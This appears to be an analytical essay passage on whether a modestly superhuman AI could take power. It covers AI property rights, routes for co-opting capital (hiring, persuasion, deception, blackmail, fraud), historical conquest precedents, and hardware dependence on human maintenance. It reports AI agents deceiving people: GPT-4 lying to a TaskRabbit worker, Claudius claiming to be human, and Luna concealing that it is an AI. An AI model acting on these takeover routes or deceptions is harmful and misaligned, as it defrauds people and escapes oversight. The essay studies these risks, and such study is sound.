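No jurisdiction appears to let an AI own property in its own name. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could allow it, because companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand are already legal persons. Human beings act for all of them, however. He argues that no country has to recognize AI as a legal person and that none should do so yet, partly because it might let companies escape blame. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay for an accident it caused, even though the car would own nothing to pay with.

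Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that bar AI from legal personhood, declare that AI is not conscious, or do something similar. They are among twelve American states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates the first three laws to 2022, 2023 and 2024. Tennessee's House approved its bill by 93 votes to 2 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). In Oklahoma, where the House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2, the sponsor told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*).

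None of these laws has an expiry date. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which earlier failed to persuade New York courts that two chimpanzees were legal persons, has challenged Utah's law in court.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* lists legislators' main motives as religious belief, child safety and making sure that people answer for the harm AI does. Legislators mostly weren't worried about an AI gathering wealth, so the laws may leave gaps. A state that refuses to recognize an AI as a person may still recognize a company that does whatever an AI recommends. Ohio's pending bill would also deny AI legal rights as a manager (*Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*).

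Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing company law might let software control a firm with no human owner. His argument relies on the limited liability company, an American type of firm whose owners can write most of its internal rules. A person would set up such a company as its only owner, sign an agreement that it will follow a certain program's decisions, give the company some money and then withdraw. The program would then control a company that could still own land and sue people.

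Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a fixed period, such as 90 days. Bayern has suggested ways around this, including two companies that own each other. Other lawyers doubt that judges would accept such a scheme, and no court seems to have ruled on one. If it worked, the AI in the factory example would no longer risk its human partner selling the factory, but the legislature could still change the law and the bank could still close the account.

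### Whether rights would make AI systems more peaceful

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that denying AI systems all rights may make conflict with them more likely. An AI whose goals differ from people's can't keep anything it earns, and people may retrain it or shut it down at any time, so it has a reason to resist. People know this, so they have a reason to shut it down first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting such AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then gain from many years of trade with people, and attacking them would end those gains.

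Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values complete control of the world at 100 and a failed attempt to take it at zero, because people would delete it. These numbers are invented. If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, its expected value is 20. An AI that is somebody's property and expects only 10 from staying peaceful does better to attack, but if rights raise the value of peace to 30, it does better to trade.

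But an AI with property rights could legally accumulate wealth. If that wealth raised an attack's chance of success to 40 percent, the attack would be worth 40, and the AI would again do better to attack. Rights therefore keep the peace only if they raise the value of peace to the AI faster than they raise its chance of winning a fight.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computers it needs, and that nobody should be able to take them away. It considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might accept this bargain only while doing so was the safest choice. It answers in part that AI systems would also need protection from each other. This is plausible if there are many independent systems of similar strength, since each would want a court that restrained the others, but less plausible if most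 are copies of one model with the same aims.

The case for rights is weaker for a modestly superhuman AI than for a more powerful one. People would still control the factories, banks and armies, so its chance of success might be 5 percent rather than 20. An attempt would then be worth 5, less than the 10 it expects if it remains property, so it would stay peaceful without any rights. Giving it property at that stage might only improve its chances later. But people who wait until an AI is dangerous before offering it rights will bargain from a weaker position.

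A narrower promise, of money alone, might bring some of the benefit. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a proposal to offer AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude financial incentives as part of safety work. The proposal requires that people can keep the promise. Human trustees could hold the money and spend it as the AI wished, so the AI would not have to become a legal person.

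Giving AIs full property rights would also raise the question of who the owner is. If an AI has a million dollars and its operator starts a thousand copies, each copy might own a thousand dollars, or all of them might own everything together. If one copy then commits fraud, it is unclear whether the victim can sue the others. *Against Coercion* leaves such questions to public debate, but a bank would need answers before opening an account for an AI.

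### Whether ownership protects people who contribute little

If AI comes to do most of the work, people will have to live mainly on what they own or on what governments give them. Some writers think ownership will then matter more than ever. At present, money is a poor substitute for talent. Jeff Bezos was already a billionaire when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, yet SpaceX, which started two years later with far less money, overtook it. If the best engineers were software, anybody with enough computers could run copies of them, and the richest owner would usually win.

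Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell expect extreme inequality if AI replaces all human labour, and propose a global tax on capital. The technology writer Ben Thompson replied that it is contradictory to imagine AI dominating the economy while property law stays the same (Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*). Under Patel and Trammell's forecast, people who own little would fare badly, but humans would still be in charge.

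*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that owning capital would not keep humans in power, even if nobody broke the law. It compares people who live off AI's work with the landed aristocrats of Europe. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance. Most of the growth came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and landowners had no way to buy a share of every promising new firm. If the old owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, their share halves after 69 rounds. The essay adds that owners often have little control over managers, who know far more about the business. AI managers would know even more and act faster.

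But unlike the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats, an AI without property rights can't own what it earns, so any wealth that today's owners failed to capture would go to other people or their companies. The essay's argument about shrinking shares assumes independent AI agents that hold their own capital, and the essay recommends preventing such agents from arising. Laws against AI ownership would help prevent them, but would not solve the problem of managers whom the owners can't understand.

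One reader replied that the outcome depends on the managers' loyalty. The aristocrats' tenants and business partners had interests of their own. If half of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching the aristocrats who owned half the capital, those aristocrats would probably have kept their position. Owners whose AI systems reliably did what they wanted would have that advantage. Other readers disagreed about how badly the aristocrats had done. Some said their heirs are still rich on average, and others answered that people remember only the families that survived.

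French nobles are a harder case, because they lost property by force. They were at most about 1 percent of the population, and many lived partly on dues that peasants owed them under old feudal titles. Alexis de Tocqueville later argued that peasants resented these dues so much because the nobles no longer governed the countryside in return. In July 1789 soldiers of the French Guards joined the crowd that attacked the Bastille, and peasants in many regions burned the records of what they owed. The National Assembly abolished some dues in August and expected peasants to buy their way out of others. Many peasants stopped paying, and in 1793 the revolutionary government cancelled the remaining dues without compensation. It also seized and sold the land of nobles who had fled abroad.

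The feudal titles had been legal, but they became worthless once nobody would enforce them. But many nobles who stayed in France kept their estates. The new governments still protected ordinary ownership of land, partly because the peasants and merchants who had bought the seized estates wanted secure titles too. Owners are apparently safer when the people who enforce the law own the same kind of property. This gives some support to Salib and Goldstein, since an AI that owned a factory would also benefit from courts that protect factories. However, European settlers in North America respected one another's titles while they took the land of the people who already lived there. AI systems might also enforce property law among themselves and ignore human claims.

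Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from property to institutions in general. They think institutions serve people largely because the institutions depend on them. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs human guards, who may refuse to shoot. If AI takes over these roles, governments and firms will have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI ever seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live mainly on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and so can listen to them less.

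They distinguish two possible results. In the milder one, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but lose influence. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would help at first, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them, so the danger would become political rather than economic.

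The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho expects the danger to come from other people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he explores an extreme scenario in which a small elite owns the AI systems and no longer needs anybody else's work. He mentions the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society when conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them. In 1876 the government replaced their hereditary stipends with bonds that paid most of them less.

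Institutions can also protect people who contribute little, and can do so for a long time. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work and no military service, yet they keep their houses and receive large pensions, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. But no country has yet tried enforcing its laws mainly with machines. Human beings staff the courts, police and armies in all these countries, and most of them have parents with pensions and hope to receive one themselves.

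Gradual disempowerment also takes time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume that AI progresses without interruption while people lose their influence, and a society with failing institutions might not be able to sustain that progress. A modestly superhuman AI would arrive while people still did nearly all enforcement, so its lack of legal standing would be a handicap. The handicap would shrink whenever a government used software that the AI could influence to replace officials who could refuse an order.

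## How an AI could gain the use of what humans already have

An AI without property rights could still direct what other people own, as a Roman slave could run his master's business. *Co-opting* means gaining the use of existing capital, organizations or people instead of building new ones. The first half of premise 4 is that an AI could not quickly co-opt much of what humans have.

An AI would have reason to take over the same wealth that makes humans hard to overtake. The comparison with chimpanzees leaves this out, because chimpanzees owned nothing that early humans could use. With no factories to buy or army to lead, humans had to build everything themselves, which took them hundreds of thousands of years. A new AI would find power plants, banks and telephone networks already running, and it could use most of them by giving the right instructions and paying the bill.

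Machines are worth much less without the people who know how to run them. An AI would usually gain more from a company whose staff still came to work than from the company's empty buildings, so it has a reason to prefer trade and persuasion to force.

### Five routes to control

Owners may hand over control to an AI because it pays. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky expects companies to put AI systems to work throughout the economy for profit, perhaps in charge of many robots and weapons. This requires an AI that does a job better or more cheaply than a person, and an owner who trusts it. The main obstacle for the AI is that the owner can take the job back, but that can become harder with time. Suppose a shipping company lets an AI choose routes, then buy fuel, then negotiate with ports. The company could dismiss the AI in an afternoon during the first year, but once the last human dispatchers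 have retired, doing so might leave ships in port for weeks.

An AI could also earn money and buy what it needs. It would have to sell something customers want. Since it has no legal standing, it would also have to get its owner or someone else to hold the profit for it. Other AI systems offering the same work would drive down the price.

An AI with money could hire people to do physical work and put their names on official forms. They would not need to share the AI's aims or even know them. Most of the hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to make a bomb. But their employer was a government, which could punish anyone who talked. An AI's employees could quit or go to the police, and the more people it hired for something suspicious, the more likely it would be that one of them did.

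Persuasion may take fewer resources than hiring, since an official who is persuaded can use the powers of his office to help the AI. Karnofsky lists several ways to win human allies, including deception, blackmail and a sincere promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. But the AI has to reach the right person, and often more than one. Many companies require two signatures for a large payment, and a court can cancel a contract that someone was deceived into signing.

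Finally, an AI could take things through fraud, theft or force. It would need a weakness that the owner had not fixed, and a way to keep what it took after the owner noticed. AI agents got into outside computer systems several times in 2026, but an owner who notices an intrusion can change the passwords or cut the power.

Each of these routes makes the others easier. An AI with money can pay employees, who can rent buildings for it. Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of property safe from shutdown could house a huge population of AI systems, which could then recruit more people and earn more money. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in civil wars people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

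### AI systems that run shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, claimed to be human, and was persuaded by staff to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

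Staff could still fool it. One employee proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January. Claudius and a second AI, acting as its chief executive, were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Another employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that his colleagues had all voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir had won the job, and the organizers had to step in.

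The AI chief executive was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous. It cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic notes that both AIs ran on the same model and so had the same blind spots. A company that used one copy of a model to supervise another might have the same trouble. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did even more damage when they tested the system in their own office. Futurism reports that the AI started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

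Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

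In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models compete on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That isn't directly comparable to the $63,000, because competitors take one another's customers. The models could also email one another, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

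Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments would not create a protective balance of power if the AIs were willing to cooperate against humans. The broken price deal is some evidence about whether they would, since models from three developers failed to keep to an agreed price for snacks. However, those models were competitors with separate bank balances, and copies of one model with one aim might cooperate better.

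Running a real shop has been harder than simulated trading. Andon Labs rented a store in San Francisco on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate card (Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026)). The store opened in April 2026. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which Andon Labs' founders called unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). By the end of April the store had lost about $13,000 (bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, relaying a Bloomberg report). It was still losing money in September, though the staff were content (t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026)). Even Claude Opus 5's balance from a year of simulated trading would have covered only six weeks' rent.

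Some of Luna's mistakes were strange. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. Two doctors who tried to buy mugs in June spent about two weeks exchanging emails with it, and the mugs arrived broken (The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*). But Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thinks the shop has no clear purpose except to advertise Andon Labs. Odd mistakes make better publicity than routine sales, so the stories that reach the press may make Luna look less competent than it is.

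### Hiring and managing people

Luna was better at finding staff than at making money. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It sometimes didn't mention that it was an AI unless asked, because it expected that telling good applicants would put them off. Fortune (2026) reports that another of Andon Labs' agents hired a barista for a café in much the same way.

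An AI can also pay for help by the task. In 2025, AI agents ran seven vending machines for Andon Labs in the offices of technology companies, and could pay Andon Labs to restock them (Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025)). In a 2023 test, researchers had GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 still needed a researcher's help to use the website, whereas Luna found a muralist and painters without help.

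Managing people for months is harder than hiring them. One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot about it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, so applicants had less to fear from an unknown employer. An AI with no company behind it would probably find fewer people willing to work for it.

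### Persuading strangers

AI systems are already better than expert humans at persuading people of political positions in text chats. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

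Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it answered almost immediately with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

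So the AI seems to have won because it could produce more facts and arguments, not because it understood people better. That makes the result more relevant to a modestly superhuman AI, which could have the same advantage in millions of conversations at once.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, and the donors had agreed to take part in a paid study. A company treasurer asked to move £10 million has rules to follow and colleagues to ask, and nobody has shown that an AI's advantage would be as large there.

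Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The charity experiment found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. A brief effect could still be enough to get a treasurer to transfer money, since he may not be able to get it back if he regrets it a month later. But an AI that needed a politician's support for years would have to keep talking to her, which would be easier if she used it every day anyway.

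### Small forces that took over large societies

None of these experiments involved much power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, examined sixteenth-century cases that did in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering people who think an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. He admits that he is not a historian.

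Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought some peoples along the way and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He entered the capital as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for some months. In the summer of 1520 the city rose against him, and he escaped with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city that August.

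Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. He kidnapped the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him, then later killed him and ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

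The East India Company's conquest of Bengal is perhaps closer to the case of an AI, because the conqueror was a business that had traded there for over a century. In June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 Company soldiers, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 men under the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who wanted the throne, and a family of powerful bankers supported the plot. Mir Jafar commanded a large part of the ruler's army and kept it out of the battle, and the Company won with few losses. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler and collected about £2.5 million. In 1765, after another war, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Indian taxpayers then paid for the mostly Indian army that the Company used to conquer much of the rest of India.

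The table compares the four cases.

| Conquest | Outsiders | Local help | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 500 Spaniards at first, 1,000 in the last attack | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors, above all from Tlaxcala | 1519–1521 |
| Peru | 168 Spaniards | Inca generals and puppet emperors | 1532–1572 |
| Indian Ocean ports | Usually about 1,000 Portuguese | Rivals of local rulers | 1506–1513 |
| Bengal | About 3,000 Company soldiers, mostly Indian | Mir Jafar and the bankers | 1757–1765 |

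In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as largely a matter of getting people to obey you. A conqueror can start with a small army, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. If every success doubles the army, 500 men become more than 100,000 after eight successes. But if it loses more men in each battle than it gains, it is soon wiped out. Whether outsiders can gain allies faster than they lose them may therefore matter more than their initial number.

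### Disease, division and help from home

Kokotajlo's critics think he gave too little weight to disease. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, argued in reply to the AI Impacts post that smallpox destroyed these empires and that Spanish skill mattered little. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Incas within a few years. Kokotajlo answered that even a tenth of the population would have outnumbered the Spaniards about a thousand to one. Barnett replied that counting the survivors is misleading, because a society that has lost nine people in ten no longer has a working chain of command.

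Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three history books. One of his arguments was that Cortés had already captured the emperor and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox struck the Aztecs. That is true, but Cortés had also lost the capital by then and retook it only after the epidemic. Disease therefore seems more important in Mexico than Kokotajlo allows, though it cannot explain the Portuguese conquests or Plassey.

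Another objection is that the conquerors could draw on an economy at home. Cortés got reinforcements, including the survivors of a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The East India Company had ships and money from London, and the Royal Navy helped it retake Calcutta a few months before Plassey. An AI would have no separate economy to draw on, because the people it wanted to control would be making its chips and electricity. On the other hand, Cortés needed interpreters and knew little about Mexico when he landed, whereas an AI would speak every major language and might already work for the organizations it wanted to control.

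Technology helped the Spanish and Portuguese a great deal. The Aztecs and Incas had no horses, steel or guns, and Portuguese ships were better than those of their enemies. But Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Kokotajlo suggests that higher intelligence might do for an AI what experience did for the Spaniards. That is possible, but the conquests provide no evidence for it, since nobody has good reason to think the Spaniards were cleverer than the Aztecs.

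Political opportunity seems to have mattered at least as much as technology. In every case the outsiders found people who wanted to use them against a rival. The most centralized societies were surprisingly easy to take over, because a conqueror who captured the ruler could give orders to everyone who obeyed that ruler. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. He found no emperor to kidnap and no tax system to take over, and only four of his party survived. The Mapuche in Chile, who also had no single ruler, resisted the Spanish for centuries.

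If everyone in a large organization follows instructions from the top, an AI that controlled the top could use all of the organization's power. This weakens the case that institutions protect people, though organizations that need many people's agreement would be harder to take over this way.

Warning also helps a society defend itself. The Incas apparently knew nothing of the Spanish conquest of Mexico ten years earlier. When American warships arrived in Japan in 1853, its leaders knew that Britain had recently defeated China. Japan bought Western weapons, copied Western industry and stayed independent. People today would probably hear within hours about an AI that openly seized a company, but they might not find out for a long time that an AI was giving the company's director bad advice.

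### Keeping control

Outsiders could take over an empire without ruling it firmly. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spanish left local nobles in charge and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. This brought in great wealth within a generation, but direct control took much longer, and the reader says the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933. An AI might likewise get money from a company long before it could make the staff do something they thought was wrong.

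The conquerors also lost power, mostly to the states behind them. The Portuguese king replaced Afonso in 1515, and rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. The Spanish crown sent a viceroy to govern Mexico in 1535, while Cortés was still alive. The British government took over the East India Company's territory in 1858. An AI that gained control of a large business might likewise lose it to its developer or a government. Although the Tlaxcalans kept some privileges, Spain broke its treaties with the local peoples who had helped Cortés, which should worry anyone to whom an AI offers a share of power.

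Secret control is also hard to maintain. Suppose an AI secretly runs a company and has a 1 percent chance of being discovered each week. It has a 59 percent chance of remaining undiscovered for a year, but only a 7 percent chance of remaining so for five years. Cutting the weekly risk to 0.1 percent would raise the five-year figure to 77 percent. Current systems are nowhere near that reliable, judging by an agent that can forget its own attendance policy.

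An AI whose owner has chosen to put it in charge can make many more mistakes without being removed. Andon Labs kept its AI, Luna, in charge even though it lost money for months and mislaid the staff rota, because the company wanted the experiment to continue. An ordinary business would be less patient with losses, but it would have little reason to replace an AI that made money.

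## How long AI would run without people to maintain it

An AI that gained control of a large technology company would still depend on people outside the company. Technicians replace broken servers, power plant crews supply electricity, and workers in many countries make parts and chemicals for the next generation of chips. If all these people stopped working, the AI would eventually stop too, so it would have a strong reason to keep them alive. This protection would remain even if courts and banks treated the AI as a citizen.

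*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which AI would no longer depend on people. Self-sufficient AI systems would have enough machinery to maintain and multiply themselves if every human vanished. Knowledge alone would not be enough. If people still built and repaired all the power plants, an AI that understood power plants perfectly might lose its electricity before it could get robots to the site.

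To stay switched on, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. Cotra thinks they could at first multiply by making their code more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same computers. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers and power plants to run the chips. Over centuries they would also need new materials when the old ones ran out, and protection from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

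The table shows roughly how long each thing an AI needs would last if everybody walked away. Several of the times are guesses.

| What the AI needs | How long it lasts unattended | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid cooling, if the pumps and their backups fail | Seconds to minutes | Chips overheat |
| Public electricity grid | Probably hours to days | Nobody clears faults or restarts plants |
| Backup diesel at full load | About two days | The tanks run dry |
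| Gas turbines on site | At most about a year before servicing | Worn parts, or the gas stops much sooner |
| Servers | Months to years | Parts fail and nobody replaces them |
| AI chips | Five to ten years, sometimes longer | Wear |
| Solar panels | About 30 years | Output slowly falls |
| Chip factories | Production stops within days | The AI feels the loss only years later |

### Hours and days: cooling and electricity

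Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In the densest AI systems, a liquid carries that heat away. Schneider Electric, which sells cooling equipment, warns in *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) that these systems can reach critical temperatures within seconds when cooling fails. Usually a spare pump takes over before that happens. If it doesn't, even a brief loss of flow can slow the hardware down or damage it permanently, according to Data Center Dynamics.

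An AI could respond to some of these failures using software alone. Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies data centers, notes that software can move work to another server or even another data center while the cooling is out. So one broken pump would not stop an AI that ran in several places. But nobody would repair the pump, and each later failure would leave the AI with fewer places to run.

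The electricity grid would probably fail sooner than the pumps. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Machines do most of the balancing, but people deal with the faults that machines cannot. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds, and the failure would have been permanent without the crews who worked into the next morning to restore power.

AI data centers make it harder to balance electricity supply and demand. The head of a power company told Fortune (2026) that a gigawatt data center can use as much electricity as Boston, and that half of that demand can disappear and return every few seconds. The swings are worst during training, when all the chips work in unison, and they wear out the equipment that supplies the power. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when one data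 center disconnected from the grid that serves 13 American states.

Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run without staff. A typical American nuclear plant employs 500 to 800 people, and its reactor shuts down automatically if the plant loses its connection to the grid. A large gas plant may need only about 30 people, but it needs a steady supply of gas. Many hydroelectric plants already run with nobody on site and might last for months. Most big solar farms would shut off when the grid failed, because their electronics rely on the grid for timing.

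Data centers keep backup generators, usually diesel, for such failures. Western Global, which supplies fuel tanks, says the normal target is 48 hours of fuel and that a two-megawatt generator burns 141.9 gallons an hour at full load. A 500-megawatt data center would need 250 of these generators, which would burn 1.7 million gallons in 48 hours. Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* gives the same total. After that, the site would need roughly a hundred tanker trucks of fuel a day. Kelly, in *Refueling Diesel*, calls refueling a site of this size during an outage nearly impossible, though he works for Enchanted Rock, which sells generators that run on natural gas.

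An AI that controlled the site could make the diesel last much longer by switching almost everything off. At 1 percent of full load, 48 hours of fuel would last 200 days. The generators could take turns, so that each ran for only 48 hours in total, well below the limit of 200 hours a year in an international generator standard that Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) discusses. The remaining five megawatts would power a few thousand chips. So an AI could keep running without the grid at a hundredth of its size, but it would need to find another source of power within about half a year.

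Some new data centers have their own power plants. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Stargate Abilene, an OpenAI site in Texas that starts with gas turbines and connects to the grid later. An AI running on such turbines would still need people to maintain them. Manufacturers typically want the combustion parts of a large turbine inspected after 8,000 to 12,000 hours, or 11 to 16 months of continuous use, and people also maintain the pipelines that supply the gas. Tom's Hardware lists spare parts and staff among the difficulties of generating power on site. Investors do not know how reliable such sites will be even with full crews, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

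### Months: servers that nobody repairs

Figures from companies that train AI models make the hardware look fragile. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that a training run on 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting took ten minutes, so the chips would do useful work only 44 percent of the time.

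These failures are frequent because the chips work in step, so one fault stops all of them. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that connects such chips, gives an example in which each chip's network link lasts five years on average, or about 44,000 hours. With 100,000 links, the first failure comes, on average, in less than half an hour. A large training run can therefore break down many times a day.

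Software also handles most interruptions. When Meta trained an earlier model on 16,000 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, but people had to intervene significantly only three times, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Salpekar and colleagues have since divided the chips into groups, so that a fault stops one group while the others continue. This raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80 percent. Some faults still took people days to trace. Seven bad machines caused 37 cases of incorrect calculations. An AI might be good at tracing such faults, since the work consists mostly of comparing data.

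But the software only takes a broken server out of service, so the data center loses capacity unless someone repairs the server. IBM reported hardware failures of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, many of which the manufacturer had to repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). The data scientist David Bader gives a much lower figure of about 9 percent of GPUs a year in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025).

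Microsoft has tried running servers without repairs. In 2018 it sealed 864 of them in a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen and sank it 117 feet deep off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. When Microsoft raised the tube two years later, the servers had failed at one-eighth of the rate on land. Its researchers think this was mainly because nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and because nobody was there to bump into anything. They suggest that an unstaffed data center could switch off the few servers that fail early and replace all its servers about every five years.

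The next table shows how much hardware would still work at each of these failure rates if every failure were permanent and the rate stayed constant. The last row applies Microsoft's eightfold improvement to Bader's figure, although nobody has tested that improvement on AI chips.

| Failure rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a month | 54% | 5% | Under 1% |
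| 2 percent a month | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 9 percent a year | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| One-eighth of 9 percent a year | 99% | 95% | 89% |

The IBM rows are probably too pessimistic, because a single faulty cable or memory module counts as a failure even though a robot could replace it. The last row is probably too optimistic, because the sea cooled Microsoft's servers, a grid on shore powered them, and they were not AI systems that can overheat in seconds. Still, the experiment suggests that computers designed to run without maintenance could last for years. If a data center's power and cooling kept working, server failures would weaken an AI slowly.

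### Years: chips and the factories that make them

The better evidence suggests that AI chips last longer than three years, the maximum people often cite. Google says it has specialized AI chips that are seven and eight years old and still running at full capacity, according to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began selling in 2020. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, traces the three-year claim to a social media post that quoted an anonymous Google employee, apparently from a service that pays insiders for interviews.

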